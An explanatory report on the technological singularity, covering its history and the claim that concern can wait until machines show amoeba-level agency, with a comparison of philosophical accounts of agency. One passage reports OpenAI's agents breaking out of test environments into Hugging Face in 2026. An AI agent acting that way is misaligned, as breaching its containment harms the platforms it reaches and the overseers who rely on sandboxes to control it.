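# The technological singularity and the claim that worry can wait until machines show basic agency

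## What is the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which people can no longer predict or control technological change, usually because machines have begun to improve their own design. Writers who take the idea seriously disagree about its date, speed and even definition. Others think it hardly deserves attention yet. In November 2014, the philosopher Alva Noë wrote that he would start worrying once machines showed the agency and awareness of an amoeba. The term "singularity" has had several meanings since the 1950s, so readers need to know what Noë was declining to worry about before they can judge his position.

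The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function's value stops being finite or defined. For example, y = 1/x is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0. Physicists borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole, where density becomes infinite in theory. A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary that light cannot escape from within, so an outside observer can learn nothing about what is inside. Writers on technology borrowed both ideas, a quantity that grows without limit and a boundary that outsiders cannot see past, and much of the later confusion comes from mixing them.

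### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is in a single sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial essay by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of computing, about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These trends seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam does not date the conversation, and he does not mention thinking machines in the sentence. It comes straight after a description of von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science.

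The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the most quoted version of his argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often omit.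 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, had used "singularity" for this prospect since 1983. He brought it to a wide audience with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four possible routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and he based his forecast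 on the steady growth of computing power.

Vinge noted that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, faster progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He argued by analogy that the change would be radical. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speeds might leave humans behind as humans have left other animals. Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the world would have very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

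The inventor Ray Kurzweil supplied the dates that most people now associate with the idea. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, usually cited as 2029. In that test a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. He put the singularity itself in 2045, and the gap between the two dates comes from a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts (2015), in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, set out step by step:

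- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world spends about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion such purchases, so each year's new hardware performs about 10²⁶ computations per second. Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together is also about 10²⁶.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶. A year's new hardware then has about a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

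Kurzweil reserved the name "singularity" for the second stage because he thought the first would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found no good reason to draw the line there. Machines that matched all of humanity in the early 2030s would surely be disruptive already. So the date 2045 is much less well supported than its precision suggests.

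### Three ideas under one word

In a short 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these writings into three schools and described a core claim and a stronger claim for each.

| Idea | Core claim | Strong claim | Associated with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
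| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future beyond that point is wholly unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away quickly and reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it | Good |

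The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who predicts the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Extending it past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines contradicts the strong horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, since progress would no longer follow the old curve once machines were doing the research at machine speed.

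Kurzweil, for example, accepts the idea of accelerating change but not the idea that prediction fails at the horizon. His book is based on the argument that the rate of innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He writes that looking past the horizon is "difficult, although not impossible", and he goes on to describe tiny robots in the capillaries of the brain and a civilisation whose intelligence is mostly non-biological. He also does not expect a singularity in the mathematical sense. In his account, growth stays finite and only looks vertical to people who have not merged with the technology.

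In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished a loose sense of the term (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion) and a strict sense in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense follows from simple arithmetic if machines that design computers double computing speed in every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that infinite speed and intelligence are physically impossible, but he thinks the process could still go far beyond human ability before it reached a limit.

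This report uses "technological singularity" broadly, to mean change that outruns human prediction or control. "Intelligence explosion" refers only to the process Good described, in which machine intelligence rises rapidly as each generation of machines designs a more capable one. An intelligence explosion is the usual proposed cause of a singularity, but people could conceivably lose control of technology without one.

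### Models, agents and levels of ability

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that uses billions of adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set those numbers through training, in which a computer runs the model on enormous quantities of examples and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to bring the output closer to what the developers want. A language model produces text this way, one fragment at a time, and does nothing on its own between requests.

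An AI agent is a program built around such a model that uses tools to carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as web search or a way to run code. The model outputs a next step, the program executes it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. This repeats until the task is complete or the program reaches a limit. Google's Cogentic, for example, is a team of agents that runs on the company's Gemini 4 model. Bauschard (2026) reports in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that in autumn 2026 Cogentic produced six research papers, which Google posted in a single day, with no human involvement after the initial prompt. Engineers call such a program an agent whether or not it acts for itself in the sense that interests philosophers.

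Human-level AI, which many sources call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, so Good's ultraintelligent machine would be one. Chalmers adds an intermediate step, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and defines superintelligence as at least as far above that human as that human is above a mouse.

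Such a ladder requires intelligence to be a single quantity on which any two systems can be compared. Chalmers adopts this assumption as a simplification and knows that it is open to challenge. The computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, could do almost nothing else. He also measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

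### The singularity as an announcement

By late 2026, prominent people in the AI industry were saying that the singularity had begun, but they did not all mean the same thing by the term.

In a June 2025 essay called "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. Fortune (2025) explains that "takeoff" means the moment when AI begins to improve itself, but Altman made clear that he did not yet mean fully automated self-improvement. In a passage that TechRadar quotes, he describes the singularity as happening "bit by bit" along one smooth exponential curve. He also predicted systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots able to do real-world tasks in 2027. Such predictions fit poorly with the event horizon metaphor, which implies that we can't foresee what lies beyond it. Altman used terms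 from all three schools of thought about the singularity, but the process he described was accelerating change.

On 25 July 2026, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Axios, in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), set this beside a milder statement by Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, who had placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity. Reporters had to supply a definition, and they chose different ones. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took Altman to mean that the technology can now improve itself, which is the idea of an intelligence explosion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, defined it as AI surpassing humans, which is closer to Vinge's idea. Experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the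 AI 'singularity'?* (2026) rejected the claim in the explosion sense, because AI cannot yet learn as it runs or make itself smarter. Someone who uses "singularity" to mean only that technology now changes faster than people can follow could agree that AI lacks these abilities and still say that the singularity is here.

That looser meaning is the common one. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported that Silicon Valley's leaders see a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke in similar terms at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that October. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) bases the claim on AI that works at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously, and advises economists and policymakers to expect significant, rapid change. Clark's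 lecture was titled "Inside the Event Horizon", but he must think some foresight is possible, since he asks his audience for it. Altman, Hassabis and Clark all help run companies that build AI, and some readers of Altman's 2025 essay had accused him of hype.

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion. He argues that AI now produces new knowledge, some of which is used to build better AI. His most direct example is OpenAI's October 2026 proof about matrix multiplication, the basic operation in AI models. The proof lowered the known upper limit on the exponent, which describes how fast the number of arithmetic steps grows as the matrices become extremely large, from about 2.37 to 9/4. A lower exponent does not by itself make any present model cheaper to train. The example shows AI contributing to the theory behind AI, but it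 does not show a loop in which each generation builds a better successor.

### Whether, when and how fast

People who argue about the singularity often treat three questions as one: whether human-level AI is possible, when it will come, and how quickly superintelligence would follow. Chalmers separates them by giving a timeframe for each step of his argument and assuming that nothing interferes, such as a disaster or a deliberate ban.

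Chalmers argues that a singularity is possible because the brain is a machine, and engineers could in principle simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that human thought depends on physical processes that no computation can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could then use those same processes, since a singularity doesn't require an ordinary computer.

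Even if a singularity is possible, it may not be near. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He was much bolder about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. He assumed only that it would happen within decades, but he thought "within years" was a reasonable guess. A person can therefore expect human-level AI to be decades away and still expect very little time between its arrival and superintelligence.

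Good was wrong about the date, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, but that error has no bearing on whether such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks that worry can wait may likewise believe that human-level AI is impossible, that it is a long way off, or that whatever follows it will be slow enough to give people time to react. Each belief needs its own evidence, because one can be wrong while the others are right.

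## Who says worry can wait, and what is the argument?

Noë, who teaches philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, made his remark about the amoeba near the end of a short argument that no machine has any intelligence. Brooks, who builds robots, reached a similar conclusion on engineering grounds the same month. Other well-known researchers have since said that AI falls short of a mouse or a cat, or compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars. They all think fear of superintelligent machines is misplaced, but some of their reasons contradict one another.

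### Noë on clocks, Watson and amoebas

Noë wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence* (2014) for a National Public Radio blog. He points out that a clock keeps time but doesn't know what time it is, and that, strictly speaking, people tell the time by using the clock. He takes the same view of Watson, the IBM computer that beat two human players at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He argues that Watson didn't answer questions or compete, and that "all the doing was on our side" because people played *Jeopardy!* with Watson.

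Noë contrasts computers, which people use to process information, with the amoeba, which gathers and even manufactures its own. An amoeba seeks nourishment, makes itself, and turns its surroundings into an environment in which some things matter to it. Noë concedes that single cells are "not very bright", but he thinks they have the beginnings of a mind. He would therefore "start worrying about the singularity" once IBM had made machines with an amoeba's agency and awareness.

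Noë's comparisons to a clock and an amoeba lead to different conclusions about when to worry. If a computer is a tool in the way a clock is, a better computer is no closer to being an amoeba, and the time to worry will never come. Yet his sentence about IBM implies that it could come, and he opens by denying only that machines smarter than people will arrive "soon". He also never explains why a machine would need an amoeba's kind of agency before it could be dangerous. He adds that in one sense people reached the singularity long ago, because clothing, writing and the abacus made them into something new. Tools can change people in this way without having agency, and many people now use "singularity" loosely to mean something close to this.

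In January 2015 Noë returned to the subject in *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'*, after a group of prominent thinkers and executives had signed a statement calling for safeguards. He described himself as a "singularity skeptic" and asked people to keep their fantasies in check until someone had made something as intelligent as an amoeba. He had also heard the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom say on the radio that superintelligent machines must be given human values. Noë replied that if machines can't have values, the task is simply to make safe appliances. If they can, he argued, they have needs that they understand and act on, which makes them persons, and calling for our values to be imposed on them amounts to advocating slavery.

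Neither alternative gives much reason to relax. Making a very capable appliance safe might be hard, and Noë doesn't discuss how hard. If the machines were persons, he admits, people would have to convince beings smarter than themselves that human lives matter, which he calls "a scary prospect". He also moves too quickly from having values to being a person. By his own account, an amoeba organises its surroundings into "a place of value", and an amoeba is not a person. A machine might likewise have something like needs without having a person's rights, a possibility the dilemma leaves out.

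Noë had not changed his mind by 2024, when millions of people were using chatbots built on language models. "Computers don't actually do anything", he writes in *Rage against the machine*, an essay for the magazine Aeon. They don't write or play, and "they don't even compute". He now says the difference between people and machines is resistance. A pianist struggles with an instrument that requires particular hand movements, and new music comes out of that struggle. Speakers argue about how to speak, and so change the language. A language model, he argues, has no concerns of its own and so has nothing to struggle with. Noë traces the confusion to Alan Turing, whose test for machine intelligence replaced speech, which is bodily and improvised, with typed text that a computer can process.

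In this essay, Noë no longer mentions the amoeba or the condition that would make him start worrying. He ends by saying that people can't help making meaning and that "no computer can do this", which is a claim about what computers are rather than how advanced they are. He acknowledges real dangers from AI, but he regards them as dangers of a tool. Better results would probably not change his mind. If told about the research papers from Google's Cogentic agents, he could answer as he did about Watson, that people at Google did research with a program.

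### Brooks and the Roomba

Brooks was responding to warnings from prominent people who worked in technology but not in AI. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published on the website Robohub, he told them to relax and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought they had seen real progress in one part of intelligence and confused it with progress towards a machine with a will.

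The progress was in deep learning, a way of training programs to recognise patterns. Such a program could tell whether a picture showed a cat, or predict from a sensor reading that part of a jet engine was about to fail. But Brooks argued that it did not grasp that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It could not explain how it knew something, say when the knowledge applied, or work out what would follow if the knowledge were false. It also had no intent, overarching goals or wants. Brooks held that a malevolent machine would need all of these, along with an understanding of human motives. The philosopher John Searle had made a related argument a month earlier, based on the absence of consciousness in computers.

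Brooks's main example was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by his former company, iRobot. He thought it had perhaps "the most volition and intention" of any robot in the world. It starts work on a schedule, navigates around rearranged furniture and avoids falling down stairs. When its acoustic sensors detect dirt rattling in the air flow, it stops exploring and circles the spot until the noise drops below a set threshold. But it can't tell a person from any other obstacle, which even a sheep can do. It doesn't know that people have anything to do with the dirt, or that houses exist.

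Brooks argued that more computing power would not close this gap. Engineers had been flying winged aircraft for over a century before they could make one land on a branch as birds do, mainly because they lacked the mathematics of stalling wings. He thought a malevolent AI would require many advances harder than that one, and that these would most likely take centuries. With spectacular luck, researchers might build AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years, and robots that used it would be useful tools, hardly aware of people.

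Some items on his list are out of date. A language model can now explain why a cat resembles a dog more than a salamander, and can reason about what would follow if a statement were false. But intent was a separate item, and a system could acquire all the other abilities without it.

Brooks's timescale is harder to defend, even on his own evidence. He cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found no difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts. Over sixty years, both groups had strongly tended to predict it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That undermines a forecast of centuries as much as a forecast of twenty years. Brooks did not explain why his own forecast should be more reliable, and he has since published others with specific dates.

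Noë and Brooks would react differently to the lizard robot, though readers often take them to be making the same point. A lizard has at least as much agency as an amoeba, so a robot that truly matched one would give Noë his reason to start worrying, whereas Brooks expected to put it to work. Brooks thinks volition comes in degrees and that the Roomba has a little, while Noë would presumably say that the Roomba does nothing and that people clean floors with it.

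### Floridi, LeCun and Ng

The philosopher Luciano Floridi shares Noë's low opinion of machine intelligence. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) wrote that Watson and the chess computer Deep Blue were both versions of the Turing machine, the mathematical model of what a computer can do, and that such a machine "lacks the intelligence even of a mouse". He argued that existing programs are no more a step towards intelligent machines than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. He gave the example of a prize-winning program from 2015. The judge told it that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Current chatbots can answer such questions, but Floridi's argument does not depend on machines failing at them, because he expected machines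 to outperform people at more and more tasks without any intelligence.

Floridi (2022) went further in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*. He argued that true AI is logically possible, but so are many things that nobody should plan for, such as being the first immortal human. He compared improving computers, which he believes have no intelligence, to adding zeros to zero. Experts who say only that the singularity is a long way off irritated him, because if a Terminator were merely "not yet possible", he wrote, "we should panic. Immediately." He therefore rejects the argument for waiting, although he shares its conclusion about superintelligence. He also disagrees with Noë about agency. Floridi holds that machines now act successfully without being intelligent, and he regards this separation as the real novelty of AI. The Moritz College of Law's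 summary of a Floridi lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes systems that "act effectively, solve problems, shape outcomes" with no understanding or intention.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist in October 2023 when he told the Financial Times that the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until researchers had a design that could rival a cat's ability to learn, as Business Insider reported. In a January 2024 interview with TIME, he said that a cat has a working model of the physical world and can plan with it, while a language model gets only text. He estimated that a large model is trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes per second, so the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes,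 about fifty times as much. When the interviewer objected that text holds far more of human knowledge than a small child's eyesight does, LeCun answered that most of what people know is common sense that they never put into words.

LeCun also argued that the wish to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals, not from intelligence, so AI systems will pursue whatever goals people set for them. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he has "no question" that machines will one day match humans in all domains, though current systems don't come close to animals in understanding the physical world or in planning.

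His view of what language models can do has shifted somewhat, but his level of concern has not changed. In 2024 he told TIME that the models "can't invent new things". At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, he made an exception for mathematics and software development, but still said that AI was not clever enough to control humanity (Park, 2026, in Korean). He had said that month that he was not worried "at all" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

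The comparison with Mars comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, available on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng used the comparison again a year later. In both years he named lost jobs as the nearer problem.

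Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that AI had roughly a one in ten million chance of causing human extinction within a century, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 800 deaths. Anyone who accepted the figure would have little reason to worry about extinction, whether or not machines had shown basic agency. Ng also told the senators that large companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that keep out new competitors, and in September 2026 he accused the industry of doing so again.

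### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets the argument out formally. Noë's version becomes valid with two premises that he leaves unstated, numbered 1 and 3 here:

1. A singularity worth fearing requires machines that act for themselves.
2. No machine yet acts for itself, even at the lowest level found in living things.
3. A danger whose first precondition is missing does not merit worry now.
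4. So the singularity does not merit worry now.

Basic agency is the least a system needs to count as acting for itself, and philosophers disagree about what that minimum is. Noë asserts premise 2 and spends nearly all of his 2014 essay on it. Brooks would qualify the premise because of the Roomba, and Floridi would accept it for intelligence but not for agency.

Brooks supports premise 1 better than Noë does, but only for intentional evil, which requires intentions more or less by definition. A machine without intentions may still be dangerous. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Forlini quoted LeCun as saying that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the fault lay with the leaky test environments meant to contain them. If he is right, AI agents can do serious unplanned damage with no will of their own, which is a problem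 for the premise.

Premise 3 is false as a general rule. A country without a single case of a disease can sensibly stock up on vaccine, although the first precondition of an outbreak, an infected person, is missing. The premise needs some further reason why this particular precondition can be left until it appears, and the authors offer three:

- Machines of this kind cannot have agency, so the precondition will never be met.
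- Agency is so far off that any effort now would be wasted.
- A recognisable sign will come first, and action should wait for it.

Each of these can be true while the others are false. If computers can't have agency, its date is irrelevant and a sign of it will never appear. Agency could be two centuries away and still call for some early work, if the work were slow enough. Someone who expected it next year could reasonably wait for a sign, provided that the sign left enough time to act. The authors combine the claims in different ways:

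| Author | Can machines act for themselves? | How far off is the danger? | What would be a reason to reconsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noë | Left open in 2014, denied in 2024 | Gives no date | In 2014, a machine with an amoeba's agency and awareness |
| Brooks | Yes, and the Roomba does so slightly | Most likely centuries | Names no sign, and a lizard's intentionality would not be enough |
| Floridi | Yes, but without intelligence | It will not happen | Evidence that computer science offers a plausible route to true AI |
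| LeCun | They will pursue goals that people set | Human-level AI was not "just around the corner" in 2024 | In 2023, a design that learns as well as a cat |
| Ng | Saw no path to software that turns evil | Hundreds of years, perhaps thousands | Names no sign |

Only Noë and LeCun say what they are waiting for. Noë is waiting for a machine that, like an amoeba, has a stake in its own survival, and LeCun for one that can learn as well as a cat. A machine could meet LeCun's standard and still, in Noë's view, do nothing at all.

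### Fear, research and law

"Worry" can mean being afraid of the danger, researching it, or passing laws against it, and an argument for putting off one of these may not apply to the others. Brooks mainly objects to the fear and calls the warnings "pure fear mongering", though he also thinks they waste time. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning researcher whom Brooks cited in 2014 for his caution about the field's claims, is concerned with public debate. In an interview by Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He is happy for people to discuss it occasionally but thinks it does great harm once it dominates the conversation.

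Ng's Mars comparison is about research. He did not know how to work productively on such a distant problem, which is a good reason for him to work on something else. It would be a weaker reason for everyone to do so, because finding out which problems can be worked on is also research, and a small group can do it with few resources.

LeCun's 2023 remark was partly about law. He compared regulating AI then to regulating aviation before modern aeroplanes existed, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Rules for machines that nobody can yet describe may well be bad, but that is no reason not to study how such machines might fail. LeCun has also dismissed some research. When a researcher leaving OpenAI called in May 2024 for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people, he replied that there should first be "the beginning of a hint of a design" for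 something smarter than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. Yet he had told TIME that January that building powerful systems with reliable guardrails would be "a long, arduous process". He expects engineers to make AI safe as they build it, much as they did with aircraft. That plan depends on progress being gradual enough for them to correct their mistakes.

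## What counts as basic agency, and have machines shown it?

Some AI programs already have basic agency if behaviour is the test, but the programs and robots now in use do not qualify if an agent must also keep itself in existence, as an amoeba does. Noë's claim that computers don't do anything therefore depends as much on the definition of "doing" as on facts about computers, and philosophers have not agreed on that definition.

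Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that philosophers have usually taken intentional human action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler. An amoeba forms no intentions, so a theory based on that model excludes it, along with every machine. Some theories that cover simpler cases are about biological agency, which belongs to a system that maintains itself and for which things can go well or badly. Others are about functional agency, which belongs to a system that selects actions to reach goals and adapts when circumstances change.

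### Agency as living things have it

In the late 1950s the biologist David Rogers filmed a human immune cell crawling after a bacterium among red blood cells. The cell follows the bacterium as it zigzags and eventually engulfs it. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) describes the film in a report on biological agency and asks whether the cell is showing agency. The foundation treats agency as a real and general feature of living things, but says that biologists have no widely accepted theory of what it is or how it arises.

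Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, proposed three conditions:

- Individuality: the system sets its own boundary with its surroundings, so that observers don't have to draw one for it. A cell does this by making its own membrane.
- Asymmetry: the system is a source of activity and does more than respond to pushes from outside. A cell that swims meets this condition, and a cell that drifts on a current does not.
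- Normativity: the system regulates its activity by norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by its own standards. A muscle spasm starts inside the body but follows no such norm.

Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as "an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and helps to keep itself going as a result. "Coupling" means the interaction between the system and its surroundings, such as taking in food and moving towards more of it. They found that even a protocell, a much simplified forerunner of a living cell, could be an agent in this sense. They also say that the definition is not restricted to living organisms, so a machine could in principle meet it.

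A cell can have norms without having a mind because it can fall apart. It holds together only while energy and matter keep flowing through it, so some events are good for it and others bad, whether or not anybody has given it a goal. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that in such systems goals take the place of equilibria. A cup of tea reaches equilibrium when it cools to room temperature, and it stays there, but a cell that reached equilibrium with its surroundings would be dead.

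Tyler Burge's account of primitive agency also starts from living things, but it focuses on which part of the organism produces the behaviour. In *Primitive agency and natural norms* (Burge, 2009), an organism acts when its behaviour is coordinated and comes from the organism as a whole. An animal's eating counts as action, but its heartbeat doesn't, because that is just something that goes on inside it. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, acts when it swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface in a coordinated way. Such behaviour has a function in the creature's life, so it can go well or badly even though the creature has no beliefs, perceptions or consciousness.

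Noë's condition requires a machine with both the agency and the awareness of an amoeba, but on Burge's account an amoeba may have no awareness. A machine could then match everything an amoeba has and still lack the beginnings of a mind.

### Agency judged by behaviour

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett approached agency through the ways an observer can predict what something will do. He described three. Physics is enough for a falling stone. For an alarm clock, it is easier to rely on the design, since we can predict that it will ring at the set time without knowing its inner workings. For a chess computer, the practical method is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out its best move. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. He held that any system whose behaviour it reliably predicts has beliefs and desires in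 the only sense that matters.

Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warm and "believes" that it is cold. It is a borderline case, because anyone who knows how a thermostat works can predict its behavior just as well without mentioning wants. He saw no sharp line between the thermostat and more complicated systems.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) defined this idea formally in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. One of their examples is a mouse that can go left or right across an icy floor to reach some cheese. Suppose the cheese is on the right and the mouse goes right. If the ice changed so that a mouse heading right usually slid left, a mouse that knew this would head left instead, because it was going right only to get the cheese.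 A ball rolling to the right would not change course for any such reason.

To find agents, Kenton and colleagues draw a diagram of causes and effects, with extra "mechanism variables" that describe how each part of the system responds to the others. For the mouse, one mechanism variable describes how slippery the floor is, and another describes the mouse's policy. If changing the slipperiness changes the policy, the mouse may be an agent.

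*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on this work and criticises it. Whether the method finds an agent can depend on whether the researcher wrote the mechanism variables into the diagram, even when the situation is essentially the same. The method also assumes that some variables represent what agents value, and nobody can apply it to a real system in practice.

The paper instead proposes measuring how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a goal. If the system repeatedly chooses among *n* options, random guessing gives each option a probability of 1/*n*. If assuming a particular goal lets the observer predict every choice with certainty, the gain is log₂ *n* bits per choice, which is one bit for two options and three bits for eight. If the assumption predicts no better than guessing, the gain is zero. A thermostat that always switches correctly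 would score one bit per choice, the maximum for a system that can only choose "on" or "off". A program that writes code chooses among an enormous number of options at each step, so its maximum score is much higher. Goal-directedness measured this way comes in degrees, and the measure does not show whether the system has a stake in the outcome.

### Four systems compared

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a switch and turns on the heating. A factory made the strip and the owner chose the temperature, so the thermostat has neither a boundary nor a norm of its own, and it is not an organism. It also fails Kenton's test. If an electrician connected the switch to an air conditioner by mistake, the strip would still close the switch when the room got cold, making the room even colder. An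 engineer would notice and rewire it, so the thermostat and engineer together would pass.

An amoeba hunting bacteria follows the chemicals they give off. More of these chemicals reach the receptors on the side nearer the bacteria, so the amoeba extends that side and pulls the rest of its body along. It makes its own membrane, moves itself and dies if it finds no food, so it meets all three of Barandiaran's conditions. Its movement is also coordinated behaviour by a whole organism, as Burge requires.

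Kenton's test gives a less obvious result for the amoeba. Suppose an experimenter made the chemical lead away from food. An amoeba with a fixed response would keep following it and starve, just as the thermostat would keep cooling the room. Natural selection might correct the response over many generations, but that would be the species adapting rather than the individual. Some evidence suggests that individuals can learn too. In 2019, Ildefonso De la Fuente and colleagues reported exposing amoebae to an electric field together with a substance typical of bacteria. Many later responded to the field alone by moving towards where the substance had been.

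Brooks's example, the Roomba, seems to look after itself by returning to its dock to recharge, but it doesn't need to recharge to stay intact. If its battery goes flat, it will work again once someone charges it, whereas a starved amoeba breaks down for good. The Roomba's result on Kenton's test is mixed. It can find another way round when a chair blocks its path, but a simple Roomba would keep circling a dirty spot even if that spread the dirt instead of removing it.

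The fourth system is a coding agent from 2026. A user asks it to repair a program that fails a test. It reads the code, makes a change, runs the test, reads the error message and tries something else. If the usual command for installing a missing component no longer works, it can look for another way to get it. The agent adapts because its actions have not had the effects it needed, so it passes Kenton's test more clearly than the amoeba does. It also passes Dennett's, because anyone who knows what it is trying to repair can make a reasonable guess at its next step, which nobody could predict from its billions of numbers.

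The agent fails the biological standards, and it is unclear what would count as the individual. The underlying model is a fixed set of numbers that can serve thousands of users at once. The program around it is ordinary software, and each run ends when the task does. Staff at a data centre keep the computers working, and nothing in the run has to maintain itself.

| Standard | Thermostat | Amoeba | Roomba | 2026 coding agent |
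|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains itself and acts by norms of its own | No | Yes | No, though it can recharge itself | No |
| Shows coordinated behaviour by a whole organism | No | Yes | Coordinated, but not an organism | Coordinated, but not an organism |
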